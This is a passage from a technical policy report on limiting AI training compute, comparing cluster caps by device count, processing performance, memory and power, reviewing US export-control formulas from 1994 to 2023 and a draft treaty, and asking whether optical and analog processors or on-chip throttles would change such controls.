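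A regulator could instead count all accelerators that can exchange data above a stated rate as one unit, even if they are in different racks. Huawei's 384 chips would then be one unit, as would NVIDIA's 72, and a wafer would belong to the same unit as the memory it depends on. This would remove the incentive to pack more chips into a rack, but the rule would also need to cap the size of a unit. Otherwise, a developer could connect a whole building at full speed and call it one machine. Inspectors would have to trace the links, including those to memory shared between machines, to find where each unit ends.

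## Should a cluster-size cap count devices or total computing power?

A cluster-size cap should count total computing power. A cap on the number of devices allows more computing power as chips get faster, while a cap on computing power stays roughly the same whichever chips a developer buys. A regulator also has to decide which machines to add together. Since the early 1990s, US rules have decided this using shared memory, link speed, the volume of a room and national borders.

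### Counting devices

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, sixteen H100s can perform this many operations in a year:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³

A cap of sixteen devices would allow both a cluster that performs 2 × 10²³ operations and one with devices a hundred times as fast, which would perform 2 × 10²⁵ in the same time. The larger figure is about Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

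Chips already on sale show the same problem on a smaller scale. Sixteen Rubin GPUs running at 22% of their peak 8-bit speed could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, almost ten times as many as the H100s. A device count also rewards manufacturers for building bigger devices. The regulator would also have to decide whether a device is a die, a package or a rack.

The US government considered counting devices and decided against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which replaced the government's formula for computer exports, listed alternatives that people had suggested since 1999. One was to count processors instead of using a formula, and others would have included memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau wrote that all of them "raised definitional problems" or required more confidential data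 from manufacturers.

However, a device count appears elsewhere in the same rule. One lightly controlled entry covered assemblies that were designed to combine 16 or more processors or had data channels totalling more than 40 megabytes per second (MB/s). The 16-processor threshold applied regardless of how fast the processors were.

Counting devices is still useful for checking whether an operator's stated total computing power is plausible. An inspector can count the accelerators by eye and multiply by the speed of the declared chip model.

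### Reference chips, memory and watts

A cap can also express computing power as a number of reference chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the H100. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. It would require groups of chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s to be kept in declared, monitored facilities.

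The table shows how many accelerators each kind of cap would allow. For Cerebras's wafer, it counts only the memory on the silicon and assumes that its speed on dense matrices, which Cerebras has not published, is at least a tenth of the listed peak.

| Accelerator | Cap of 16 devices | TPP of 16 H100s | Memory of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 16 | 106 | 13 |
| Rubin GPU | 16 | 1 | 4 |
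| Cerebras WSE-3 | 16 | 1 at most | 29 |

The H20 computes slowly but has a lot of memory, so a cap on TPP alone would allow 106 of them. The wafer computes quickly but has little memory of its own. Applying both caps and using whichever is lower deals with both chips. Scher and colleagues consider speed more important than memory.

The Rubin row also shows an ambiguity in the draft. One Rubin GPU equals about four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but almost nine by TPP, because Rubin gains so much speed at 8 bits. The draft adds up TPP for clusters, so two Rubin GPUs would exceed the cap, whereas a cap based on 16-bit speed would allow three.

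A cap could also be set in units of electric power, which a meter on the supply line can measure directly and in the same way for any kind of processor. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) already uses power to define a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. That figure is not a cap, because the order is meant to speed up construction.

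The disadvantage of a limit in watts is that it favours efficient machines. By the figures in the previous section, 100 megawatts could run Rubin racks with a combined speed of 160,000 PFLOPS, but Huawei CloudMatrix machines with a combined speed of only about 54,000 PFLOPS. A power cap would also allow more computing as chips become more efficient, much as a cap on the number of devices does as chips become faster.

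Bandwidth works poorly as the only unit because it does not measure how much computing power is at either end of a link. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare possible triggers for a pause in AI development and prefer either the total operations in a training run or operations per second. They think memory speed and interconnect bandwidth help explain what a cluster can really do, but are too complex and variable to be the main trigger, so they would use these measures for secondary checks.

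### Weaknesses of counting operations per second

Legal limits on computing power normally use the theoretical maximum, which real training runs never reach. DeepSeek's run achieved between 22% and 44% of its chips' rated speed, depending on which numerical precision the rating uses. Two clusters with the same rating can therefore differ by a factor of two in useful work. A regulator could measure actual speed instead, but an operator could then run the test badly on purpose.

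Number formats cause a larger distortion. *Back to Bits* (2025), a paper on measuring computing performance, explains that for about 40 years people could assume an "operation" meant an addition or multiplication of 64-bit numbers. With new formats, that assumption no longer holds. A Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. A rule that counts operations without regard to the bit length of the numbers can give results that differ almost ninefold for the same chip.

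TPP reduces this problem by multiplying speed by bit length. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, so a developer who switches from 8 to 4 bits doubles the number of operations without changing TPP. If 4-bit training works about as well as 8-bit training, the same TPP cap would allow twice as much training.

The treaty draft counts a training run's operations as the number performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a 4-bit operation counts in full. But it measures clusters in TPP, where a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at 50% of their 8-bit speed would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster with the same TPP, but with chips that run twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, would take one year at the same utilisation.

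Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing, because developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations today. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms, which is much more intrusive than limiting hardware.

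The alternative is to revise the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less computing than before. They point to the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without Parliament's full approval. In the treaty draft, the head of the technical body could change the size of permitted clusters immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China, the initial members of the governing council, approved it, so either could block a stricter cap.

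A fixed threshold, by contrast, becomes stricter as chips get faster, because ordinary equipment eventually crosses it. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that the US rules for AI chips would also cover general-purpose processors fast enough to pass the threshold. The government apparently either did not mean to include these processors or did not expect them to become that fast for some years.

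A limit on computing power can thus become both too weak to prevent dangerous training and too broad in the equipment it covers. Lowering the limit would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

### The export formula used until 2006

US export rules once included a formula, called composite theoretical performance (CTP), that combined computing power and link speed. *Back to Bits* dates it to 1991. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security), contains the full method. CTP was measured in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

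The calculation began with the speed of each processor, multiplied by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL was the length of the numbers in bits. A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as one half.

The formula then added the processors together, from the fastest to the slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

TP is the adjusted speed of a processor, and C is a discount factor. For processors that did not share memory, C was 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th, and 0.30 for the rest. If a processor's links carried less than 20 MB/s in total, the rule reduced C in proportion. At 10 MB/s, for example, C was half as large. This reduction did not apply to the 2nd to 12th processors if they were faster than 50 Mtops.

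Take a machine with 64 processors of 100 Mtops each, so that the simple sum is 6,400 Mtops. With links of 20 MB/s or more, its CTP is:

100 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60) = 4,345 Mtops

With links of 2 MB/s, it is:

100 × (1 + 11 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.075 + 32 × 0.06) = 1,267 Mtops

The 1994 rule defined a supercomputer as any computer of 1,500 Mtops or more, so this machine was a supercomputer with fast links but not with slow ones. A manufacturer could avoid the stricter controls by slowing the links, as NVIDIA did with the A800 almost three decades later. Under the 1994 formula, though, a buyer who added enough processors would cross the threshold again even with slow links, which was not true under the 2022 rule for chips.

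A bigger gap in the formula was that it added processors together only if they shared memory or used specially designed hardware to work as one machine. It excluded processors connected by a local area network, the ordinary kind in an office or laboratory. As those networks improved, buyers could build a powerful cluster from processors that the formula did not add together.

Around 2000, the congressional audit agency GAO found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) from readily available components. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that Mtops was an outdated and invalid measure, partly because it ignored such clusters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the computer industry also argued that the measure no longer reflected rapid innovation.

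The thresholds became outdated even faster than the formula. The 1994 rule raised the supercomputer threshold almost eightfold from 195 Mtops. In 1998, the general control level for national security rose from 260 to 2,000 Mtops. A single 400 Gb/s adapter now carries 2,500 times the 20 MB/s standard for a fast link in each direction.

### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), following an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The new formula counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

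APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

R is the peak speed of a processor in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau gave vector processors the higher weight because vector supercomputers came closer to their peak speed in important applications. It set the control level at 0.75, which a machine with non-vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second.

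The change removed the discount for slow links, so processors that shared memory or used special hardware now counted in full, apart from the weights. Processors on a local area network still did not count together. The Bureau openly accepted this gap, noting that Chinese institutions had already built some of the world's fastest computers by clustering ordinary parts. It set the threshold to focus on specialised machines that were harder to obtain.

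This was reasonable for scientific computers in 2006, but it does not suit AI. The Bureau excluded short numbers because they made cheap processors look up to twice as capable as they were for scientific work. AI developers later found that short numbers were enough for training. Under the APP formula, a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has a speed of zero, however fast it trains a model. Read literally, the network exclusion would now cover AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, because many such clusters use Ethernet.

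### Rooms, links and borders

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer, for its controls on China, by its computing power within a given volume. The system must have a collective peak of at least 100 PFLOPS at 64 bits, or 200 PFLOPS at 32 bits, "within a 41,600 ft³ or smaller envelope", which is the volume of 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet each. The definition sets no minimum link rate.

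NVIDIA lists the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 PFLOPS. An operator who put only three in each of those racks would stay below the limit in any one room and could connect the rooms by fibre. This would waste a lot of floor space and get harder as chips become faster. But the definition has the same weakness as APP, because a chip designed for AI may be very fast at 8-bit operations and slow at 32-bit and 64-bit ones.

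The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second and used a link rate of 100 Gb/s instead of a volume. The Bureau later proposed detailed reporting requirements (Federal Register, 2024) and asked for comments on raising the link rate to 300 Gb/s. Companies would have had to report every quarter on clusters they owned or planned to acquire within six months. The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or training runs.

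The proposal applied to machines "transitively connected" above the stated rate. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link. This prevents an operator from claiming that one cluster is several smaller ones because some of its machines aren't directly connected.

However, even servers with one 100 Gb/s adapter each can keep up with data parallelism in the Llama 3.1 example, so the order's link rate was already too high to identify every cluster that could train a large model. Raising it to 300 Gb/s would have matched new equipment, but the bandwidth required for training had not changed.

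The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second quickly became outdated because it ignored bit length. In 2023, a company needed about 50,000 H100s to reach it with 8-bit arithmetic. Forty Rubin racks, with fewer than 3,000 GPUs in total, can now reach it with 4-bit arithmetic. The proposal included a plan to update the conditions, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

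In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration introduced caps on how much AI computing power most countries could import. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The caps counted the total imported into each country, so they didn't need a link rate to decide which chips to add together. But they treated one large cluster the same as a thousand small ones with the same total computing power. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the caps. If they had stayed in place, the three-year allocation would now cover only about 78 Rubin racks.

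### The cap in the treaty draft

Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s, if the chips work on a shared task, or if they are in the same location. For example, three servers with eight H100s each in the same building form a covered cluster, even if no cable connects them.

This prevents operators from avoiding the rule by slowing their links. Adding up the bandwidth between servers also stops them from avoiding it by replacing one fast cable with many slower ones. However, the rule may count unrelated machines as one cluster. Three companies that each rent space for one server in the same building would together have a covered cluster. The draft's justification is that the consequence is monitoring, not a ban on using the chips.

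The cap of 16 is a compromise, because a lower cap would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would exceed the cap by accident. At 50% of their 8-bit speed, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week, the threshold at which monitoring of training runs begins. Scher and colleagues think authorities can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They nevertheless mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later cap.

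The draft defines AI chips as a subset of chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. A new kind of accelerator made with an older process could therefore fall outside the cap, however fast it was, unless the parties changed the definition.

The table compares the main precedents and shows how much current equipment would reach each threshold.

| Rule | What it counts | What joins machines | Equipment that reaches it |
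|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, supercomputer level of 1994 | Operations adjusted for length and link speed | Shared memory or special hardware | Less than a thousandth of an H100 |
| APP, level of 2006 | 64-bit operations | Shared memory or special hardware | Less than a tenth of an H100 |
| Supercomputer definition, 2022 | 64-bit or 32-bit operations | A volume of 41,600 cubic feet | About 1,500 H100s |
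| Executive order, 2023 | Operations of any length | Links above 100 Gb/s | 40 Rubin racks |
| Country caps, 2025 | TPP | A national border | 78 Rubin racks |
| Treaty draft, 2025 | TPP or memory | Location, links above 25 Gb/s or a shared task | Two Rubin GPUs |

### Computing power and link rate together

A workable cap would treat accelerators joined by fast links as one unit and limit each unit's total computing power. Slow links would separate one unit from another, but a chip with slow links would still count toward its unit's limit instead of being exempt, as such chips were in 2022.

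Suppose the cap is 128 H100-equivalents, the size of the pod in the Llama example, or a TPP of about 2.03 million. Two pods count as separate units only if each exchanges no more than 1 Mb/s with everything outside it, the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024. The inspector starts with any accelerator, includes every other one connected to it by faster links, directly or through others, and sums their TPP.

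The table applies this test to a site with eight pods.

| What each pod contains | Links between pods | Largest unit | Its TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 1 Mb/s | One pod | 2.0 million | Allowed |
| 128 H100s | 400 Gb/s between two of the pods | Two pods | 4.1 million | Too large |
| 128 H100s | 400 Gb/s in a chain through all eight | Eight pods | 16.2 million | Too large |
| 128 Rubin GPUs | 1 Mb/s | One pod | 17.9 million | Too large |
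| One device as fast as 100 H100s | 1 Mb/s | One device | 1.6 million | Allowed |

Either a cap of 128 devices per pod or a limit on links alone would have allowed the Rubin pods. The last row shows that the test also works for a very fast device. At 40% of its peak speed, that device could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, fewer than the 1.6 × 10²⁴ of a pod with 128 H100s. The test depends on a fair TPP for the device, which may be hard to determine for an analog processor.

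The result would be different with the treaty draft's link rate of 25 Gb/s. With the low-communication method DiLoCo, the Llama pod needed an average of only 2.1 Gb/s, so two pods with a 20 Gb/s link could train a model together while staying below the threshold. The draft would still cover them if they were at the same site or if an inspector could show that they were working on the same task. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gb/s to avoid covering home internet connections, so that rate is a poor guide to how slow the links between declared pods should be.

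The strict version would make new equipment less useful to its operators. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has a TPP of about 10 million, five times the cap, so its owner would have to divide it into groups of no more than 14 GPUs. Such a group has about 4 TB of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, but the owner would lose much of the benefit of the rack's fast network. Raising the cap to fit the whole rack would also allow pods of almost 640 H100s, each of which could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, eight times the treaty draft's limit for a training run.

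## Would network controls survive a move to optical or analog processors?

Network controls would survive a move to today's optical and analog processors, because these still rely on digital electronics and ordinary network links. The controls would lose much of their effect if one new device could replace hundreds of GPUs. They would be harder to inspect if light carried results between processors without conversion to digital data. Both problems concern future designs, since the strongest results of 2025 and 2026 are still far from training a large language model.

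### How light and electric current multiply a matrix

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a matrix of weights (parameters) by a list of inputs. Each output is a weighted sum:

yⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢ × xᵢ

A simple optical processor encodes each input as the brightness of a light beam. The beam passes through an element that dims it in proportion to a weight, and a detector measures the combined light of all the beams for one output. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra et al., 2026) describes a grid of this kind with nine inputs and three outputs. Other designs split and recombine the beams, so the weights determine how much the light waves reinforce or cancel each other.

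An analog in-memory processor multiplies and adds using electric currents. Each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, and the input arrives as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is the product of the two, and the currents of all the cells on a shared wire add up without further circuitry. Because the weights stay in the cells, the processor doesn't have to fetch them from a separate memory.

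Optical and analog processors usually take digital inputs and have to produce digital outputs. *Speeding up Fermionic Lattice Calculations with Photonic Accelerated Inverters* (2024) describes the usual arrangement for optical chips, in which a general-purpose processor hands part of its work to the optical chip, much as it would to a GPU, with digital-to-analog converters at the chip's inputs and analog-to-digital converters at its outputs.

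The converters take time and energy, but larger grids perform more multiplications per conversion. A grid with n inputs and n outputs performs n² multiplications with 2n conversions, or n/2 multiplications per conversion, which is 64 for a 128-by-128 grid. Meyer's grid performs 27 multiplications with 12 conversions, or about two per conversion.

Digital electronics also store the data between layers and carry out the steps that are not weighted sums. In training, they would normally also hold the gradients and calculate the new weights. An optical or analog machine would send gradients to another pod through the same adapters and cables as a GPU server, and an inspector could limit them in the same way.

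### The results of 2025 and 2026

The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes two large optical processors. One, from Lightmatter, has four 128-by-128 optical cores stacked on digital control chips. It ran the image-recognition model ResNet, the language model BERT and an algorithm that plays Atari games. It uses 78 watts to perform 65.5 trillion operations per second, a speed Lightmatter quotes for a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale. The other processor has a 64-by-64 grid with more than 16,000 optical components.

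A Rubin GPU is about 60 times as fast as Lightmatter's processor in 16-bit arithmetic. It also uses less energy per operation, about 0.6 picojoules by NVIDIA's figures, including a share of the data centre's other equipment, compared with about 1.2 picojoules for Lightmatter's chip. The number formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no energy advantage for optics yet.

Jost, Karpov and colleagues (2025) claim the highest speed, 262 trillion operations per second (TOPS), in *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator*. They tested the machine on handwritten digits and on detecting network attacks, which are both tiny tasks by the standards of current AI.

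Analog memory is further along than optical processors for running language models. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, used a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips to study how noise affects these models. An ordinary language model can't revise a token after writing it, so an early error affects everything that follows. Diffusion language models refine a whole masked text over several rounds, and they tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights. But earlier studies of language models in analog memory covered only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

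Training is harder than inference on optical processors, partly because it requires multiplying negative numbers by negative numbers, and brightness is never negative. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) presents a 16-by-16 optical core, ZEN-2, that handles positive and negative numbers directly and supports backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

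| Processor | Size | Reported result | Use shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | Four 128 × 128 cores | 65.5 trillion operations per second at 78 W | Inference |
| 64 × 64 accelerator, 2025 | More than 16,000 optical components | 1 GHz, delay of 3 nanoseconds | Matrix multiplication |
| Jost and colleagues, 2025 | Optical router with many colours of light | 262 trillion operations per second | Inference on small tasks |
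| Meyer and colleagues, 2026 | 9 inputs, 3 outputs | Works with the standard AI software PyTorch | Inference |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 16 flash-memory chips | Diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times the noise | Inference |
| ZEN-2, 2026 | 16 × 16, reused for 256 × 256 | About 10-bit precision over 60 rounds | Operations needed for training |

ZEN-2 kept its precision over 60 successive rounds with 64-by-64 matrices. A dense language model with 120 blocks needs at least several hundred successive multiplications in every training step, and its matrices can be more than 16,000 numbers wide. According to the ZEN-2 paper, one accurate multiplication does not guarantee accuracy after many. An earlier optical core, described in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate*, was trained to classify images of 112 by 112 pixels. It ran at 120 billion operations per second, about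 1/33,000 of a Rubin GPU's 16-bit speed.

### A faster core in the same kind of cluster

If an optical core made every accelerator in the Llama pod ten times as fast and the developer changed nothing else, the pod's gradient traffic would grow tenfold, to 1,300 GB/s each way, and an interconnect limit would constrain training more. Under the 1 GB/s limit that the US government suggested in 2023, exchanging the gradients would still take 812 seconds per step. The faster core would cut computing time from 6.2 to 0.6 seconds per step, saving less than 1% of the total time.

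The overall speedup would probably be smaller than the core's. If matrix multiplication takes 90% of the computing time and a new core does it ten times as fast, the whole step becomes only 5.3 times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. The pod's demand for bandwidth would rise by the same factor.

Noise in the core would not help a developer get around the limit. Random noise in the gradients increases the critical batch size, so each pod can usefully process more tokens between exchanges. But the developer needs those extra tokens to average out the noise, and the minimum number of exchanges stays the same.

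The faster pod also needs ten times as much bandwidth for inference, so a regulator would have to raise Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit from 125 KB/s to 1.25 MB/s. This would keep the margin between training and inference, but each pod could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year on its own, more than the EU AI Act's threshold. The regulator would therefore also have to make the pods smaller, which requires a cap on computing power.

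### One device that replaces many

If a processor had enough local memory to train a whole model by itself, it would not need to send gradients to other processors, so an interconnect limit would not restrict that training.

The device would have to be fast as well as large. One that could hold Llama 3.1 405B but was only as fast as a single H100 would take about 3,000 years to train it. A device as fast as 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Six of these could together perform more operations in that time than Rahman estimates for GPT-5, and six groups are well within the range in which low-communication training has worked. A cap on total computing power would still apply to them.

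Current optical cores can't hold all of a large model's weights at once. Lightmatter's four grids hold 65,536 weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has about six million times as many, so the chip has to keep loading new weights from digital memory.

Analog memory is a more plausible route because the cells that compute also store the weights. It may suit mixture-of-experts models especially well, since they have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* cites a 2025 study by Büchel and others in which these models scaled better than dense ones on a three-dimensional in-memory design.

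Training would still be a problem for the flash cells in Feng's cluster. The Llama run took about a million steps, and each step changes the weights. Flash cells typically wear out after 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites. Engineers could collect many small changes in digital memory before rewriting a cell, but this would lose part of the benefit of computing where the weights are stored. They could also use a more durable kind of memory.

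### A core that cannot train

If analog and optical processors remain too imprecise for training, they won't need to exchange gradients, so limiting the bandwidth between them won't prevent any training. A regulator could then allow them fast links, provided that the rest of the machine can't train models either. This is difficult to check, because the digital processors beside the optical core may be able to train models.

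A developer would still train the models on digital machines. *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* explains that engineers usually optimise an optical processor's settings in a digital simulation and then transfer them to the device. The article tests an alternative, in which the hardware learns by trial and error. For a large language model, the digital training cluster would remain the target of regulation, and the optical machines would run the finished model.

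Inference-only processors could still make more training possible. In the INTELLECT-2 run, generating attempts at problems used 80% of the computing. If optical processors took over that work, a developer could use all of its GPUs to update the model, five times as many as before. A limit on the links between GPU pods would slow the exchange of gradients, but a cap on the number of GPUs would not prevent the increase, because the developer would have no more GPUs than before.

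In a middle case, the optical core is good enough for the forward pass but not for computing gradients. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations that training requires for each parameter and token, so even an infinitely fast optical core would make training only 1.5 times as fast and raise the bandwidth the pod needs by half.

### Light that passes from core to core

Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, describe a choice between building larger optical multipliers and building deep networks that stay optical from end to end, which would remove the converters between layers. If light also went straight from one processor to another, no electronic counter on the link could read, measure or sign the data, because the signal would stay optical, as it does in an optical circuit switch.

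One fibre might carry a lot of data. *Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System* describes an optical chip that processed five 25 Gb/s signals, each in a different colour, through a single element. By the paper's calculation, up to 109 signals could in theory share the element. At 25 Gb/s each, they would carry about 340 GB/s, more than twice what the Llama pod needs for its gradients.

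An inspector could still forbid any direct optical path out of a pod. Every fibre leaving the pod would have to end at an electronic limiter, which converts the light into bits and caps their rate. Inside the pod, light could travel freely, as data now do over NVLink. The limit would therefore still work at inspected sites, but a fibre that inspectors missed would bypass it entirely, and no identity check or meter in the processor would reveal that fibre.

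Inspectors might also find it harder to tell which devices belong to the network. *LightIN* is a programmable optical chip whose cells the operator can set either to perform multiplication or to route light. Sealing the switches would not be enough if the processors could open a new path. So far, the chip has handled only 4-by-4 matrices.

Gradients are unlikely to stay in the form of light for a whole training step. A pod adds them up over all its tokens, which takes 6.2 seconds in the Llama example. Light in fibre travels more than 1.2 million kilometres in that time, so some kind of memory has to hold the sums. Activations are more likely to stay as light, because they pass from one layer to the next almost at once. An all-optical link would therefore help a developer most with pipeline parallelism, which needs only about 1.4 GB/s between two halves of the Llama model.

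Even then, the developer has to keep many activations until the backward pass, so some of the optical signals would have to be converted into stored data. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft computer that avoids digital conversions between the rounds of a calculation, but only within a single machine and for inference and optimisation. It leaves open whether anyone could train a large model this way.

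### Throttles that belong to GPUs

Some controls act inside the accelerator instead of on its links. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated circuits that slow a running A100. Their aim is to restrain a dangerously behaving AI system without shutting down the whole chip. The circuits act on the L2 cache, which all the cores share, and on the small shared memory inside each group of cores.

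The table shows how much performance falls at the strongest setting tested, which was an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

| What the circuit restricts | Reading a prompt | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Data rate of the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% drop in speed makes the work take five times as long. The circuits are small, with about 10,000 one-bit storage elements or fewer for each mechanism. They slowed six non-AI workloads much less than the AI ones, except for a simulation method that depends heavily on shared memory. The slowest throttle settles after about 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and colleagues give this as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 MHz it is only 57 microseconds.

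These percentages depend on how a GPU works. When a GPU reads a prompt, its cores repeatedly fetch the same data from the L2 cache, so shrinking the cache forces them to wait for slower memory. An analog in-memory processor never fetches its weights, so a throttle on a cache would at most delay its inputs. An optical core that loads its weights from digital memory would be easier to slow in this way, but engineers would have to find its bottleneck separately. Ma and colleagues expect their results to hold for nearly all GPU designs, but they make no such claim for other kinds of processor, and they simulated only inference.

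The nearest equivalent to an on-chip throttle for an optical or analog core would be a throttle on the converters that turn digital data into analog signals and back. Halving their rate halves the number of matrix multiplications per second, regardless of how the core does the multiplication. Existing circuit designs would need changes to work this way, whereas a limiter outside the pod works with any accelerator that sends ordinary packets.

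The effects of a throttle and an interconnect limit also overlap. A pod whose chips run at a fifth of their speed produces gradients at a fifth of the rate and needs a fifth of the bandwidth. If the links already slow training more than a hundredfold, the throttle adds almost nothing to the length of a run across many pods. It would substantially slow training inside one pod, which the interconnect limit does not affect.

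### What US export law says about them

The 2022 text of entry 3A090 explicitly covered analog processors. Paragraph a.3 applied to "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 8, was 4,800 or more. A technical note from the Bureau of Industry and Security listed examples such as units that use photonics, memristors (a kind of analog memory cell) or analog weights. Another paragraph let the Bureau add up the analog and digital parts of one chip. As with digital chips, the entry applied only if the chip's links also reached 600 GB/s.

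An analog chip therefore had to perform 600 trillion operations per second to qualify. Jost's accelerator, at 262 trillion, would have scored 2,096, less than half the threshold. Lightmatter's processor would have scored 524.

The 2023 rule deleted these paragraphs. The new text covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) or performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the change as a way to simplify and clarify the calculation. Read literally, the new text leaves out purely analog or optical chips, however fast they are.

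It is less clear whether the 2023 entry covers a chip that mixes digital units with optical or analog ones. A note to the entry still lists "in-memory processors" and "neural processors" among the circuits it covers, though many of these are digital. TPP is also a total over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". The Bureau could argue that one digital unit brings a chip into the entry and that the optical core's operations then count. An exporter could answer that the digital units must reach the threshold on their own. The exporter's case looks stronger if the optical core sits on a separate chip in the same package.

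The 2023 formula for performance density divides TPP by the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors. Feng's flash chips are made on a 28-nanometre process, which normally uses planar transistors, so the counted area would be zero and the density would be undefined.

A much broader entry, 4A004, covers three unusual kinds of computer and their specially designed components, with no minimum speed. Two of them matter here:

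- "Neural computers" imitate neurons and can change the weights and number of their connections in hardware, based on previous data.
- "Optical computers" use light to represent data, and their logic elements are "based on directly coupled optical devices".

The entry carries a national-security licence requirement, which also applies to China. Its definition of a neural computer better fits a processor that learns in its own hardware than one that only runs a trained model. Its definition of an optical computer fits a machine in which light passes directly from one element to the next. A hybrid such as Lightmatter's turns the light into electrical signals after each multiplication, so an exporter might argue that its optical parts are not directly coupled.

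In 2023, when the Bureau tightened its controls on AI chips, it also added paragraph 4A004.z, which applies to computers in 4A004 that also meet the performance parameters of 4A090. But 4A090 covers computers that contain a chip above the limit in 3A090, and that limit refers to digital processing units. Under a note to 4A090, "computers" include analog computers, but this does little to extend the control to a computer whose chip has no digital processing unit.

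The lightly controlled entry 3A991.p covers chips with a speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second. It does not mention digital units, so it would probably include both Lightmatter's processor and Jost's. A government could add analog units to 3A090 again, using the 2022 text as a model, but deciding what their speed is would be harder.

### Counting an analog operation

TPP multiplies speed by bit length. In a digital chip, the designer fixes the bit length of each number. In an analog core, the number of levels that the detector can tell apart depends on noise. Engineers convert this into an effective number of bits:

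effective bits = (signal-to-noise ratio in decibels − 1.76) ÷ 6.02

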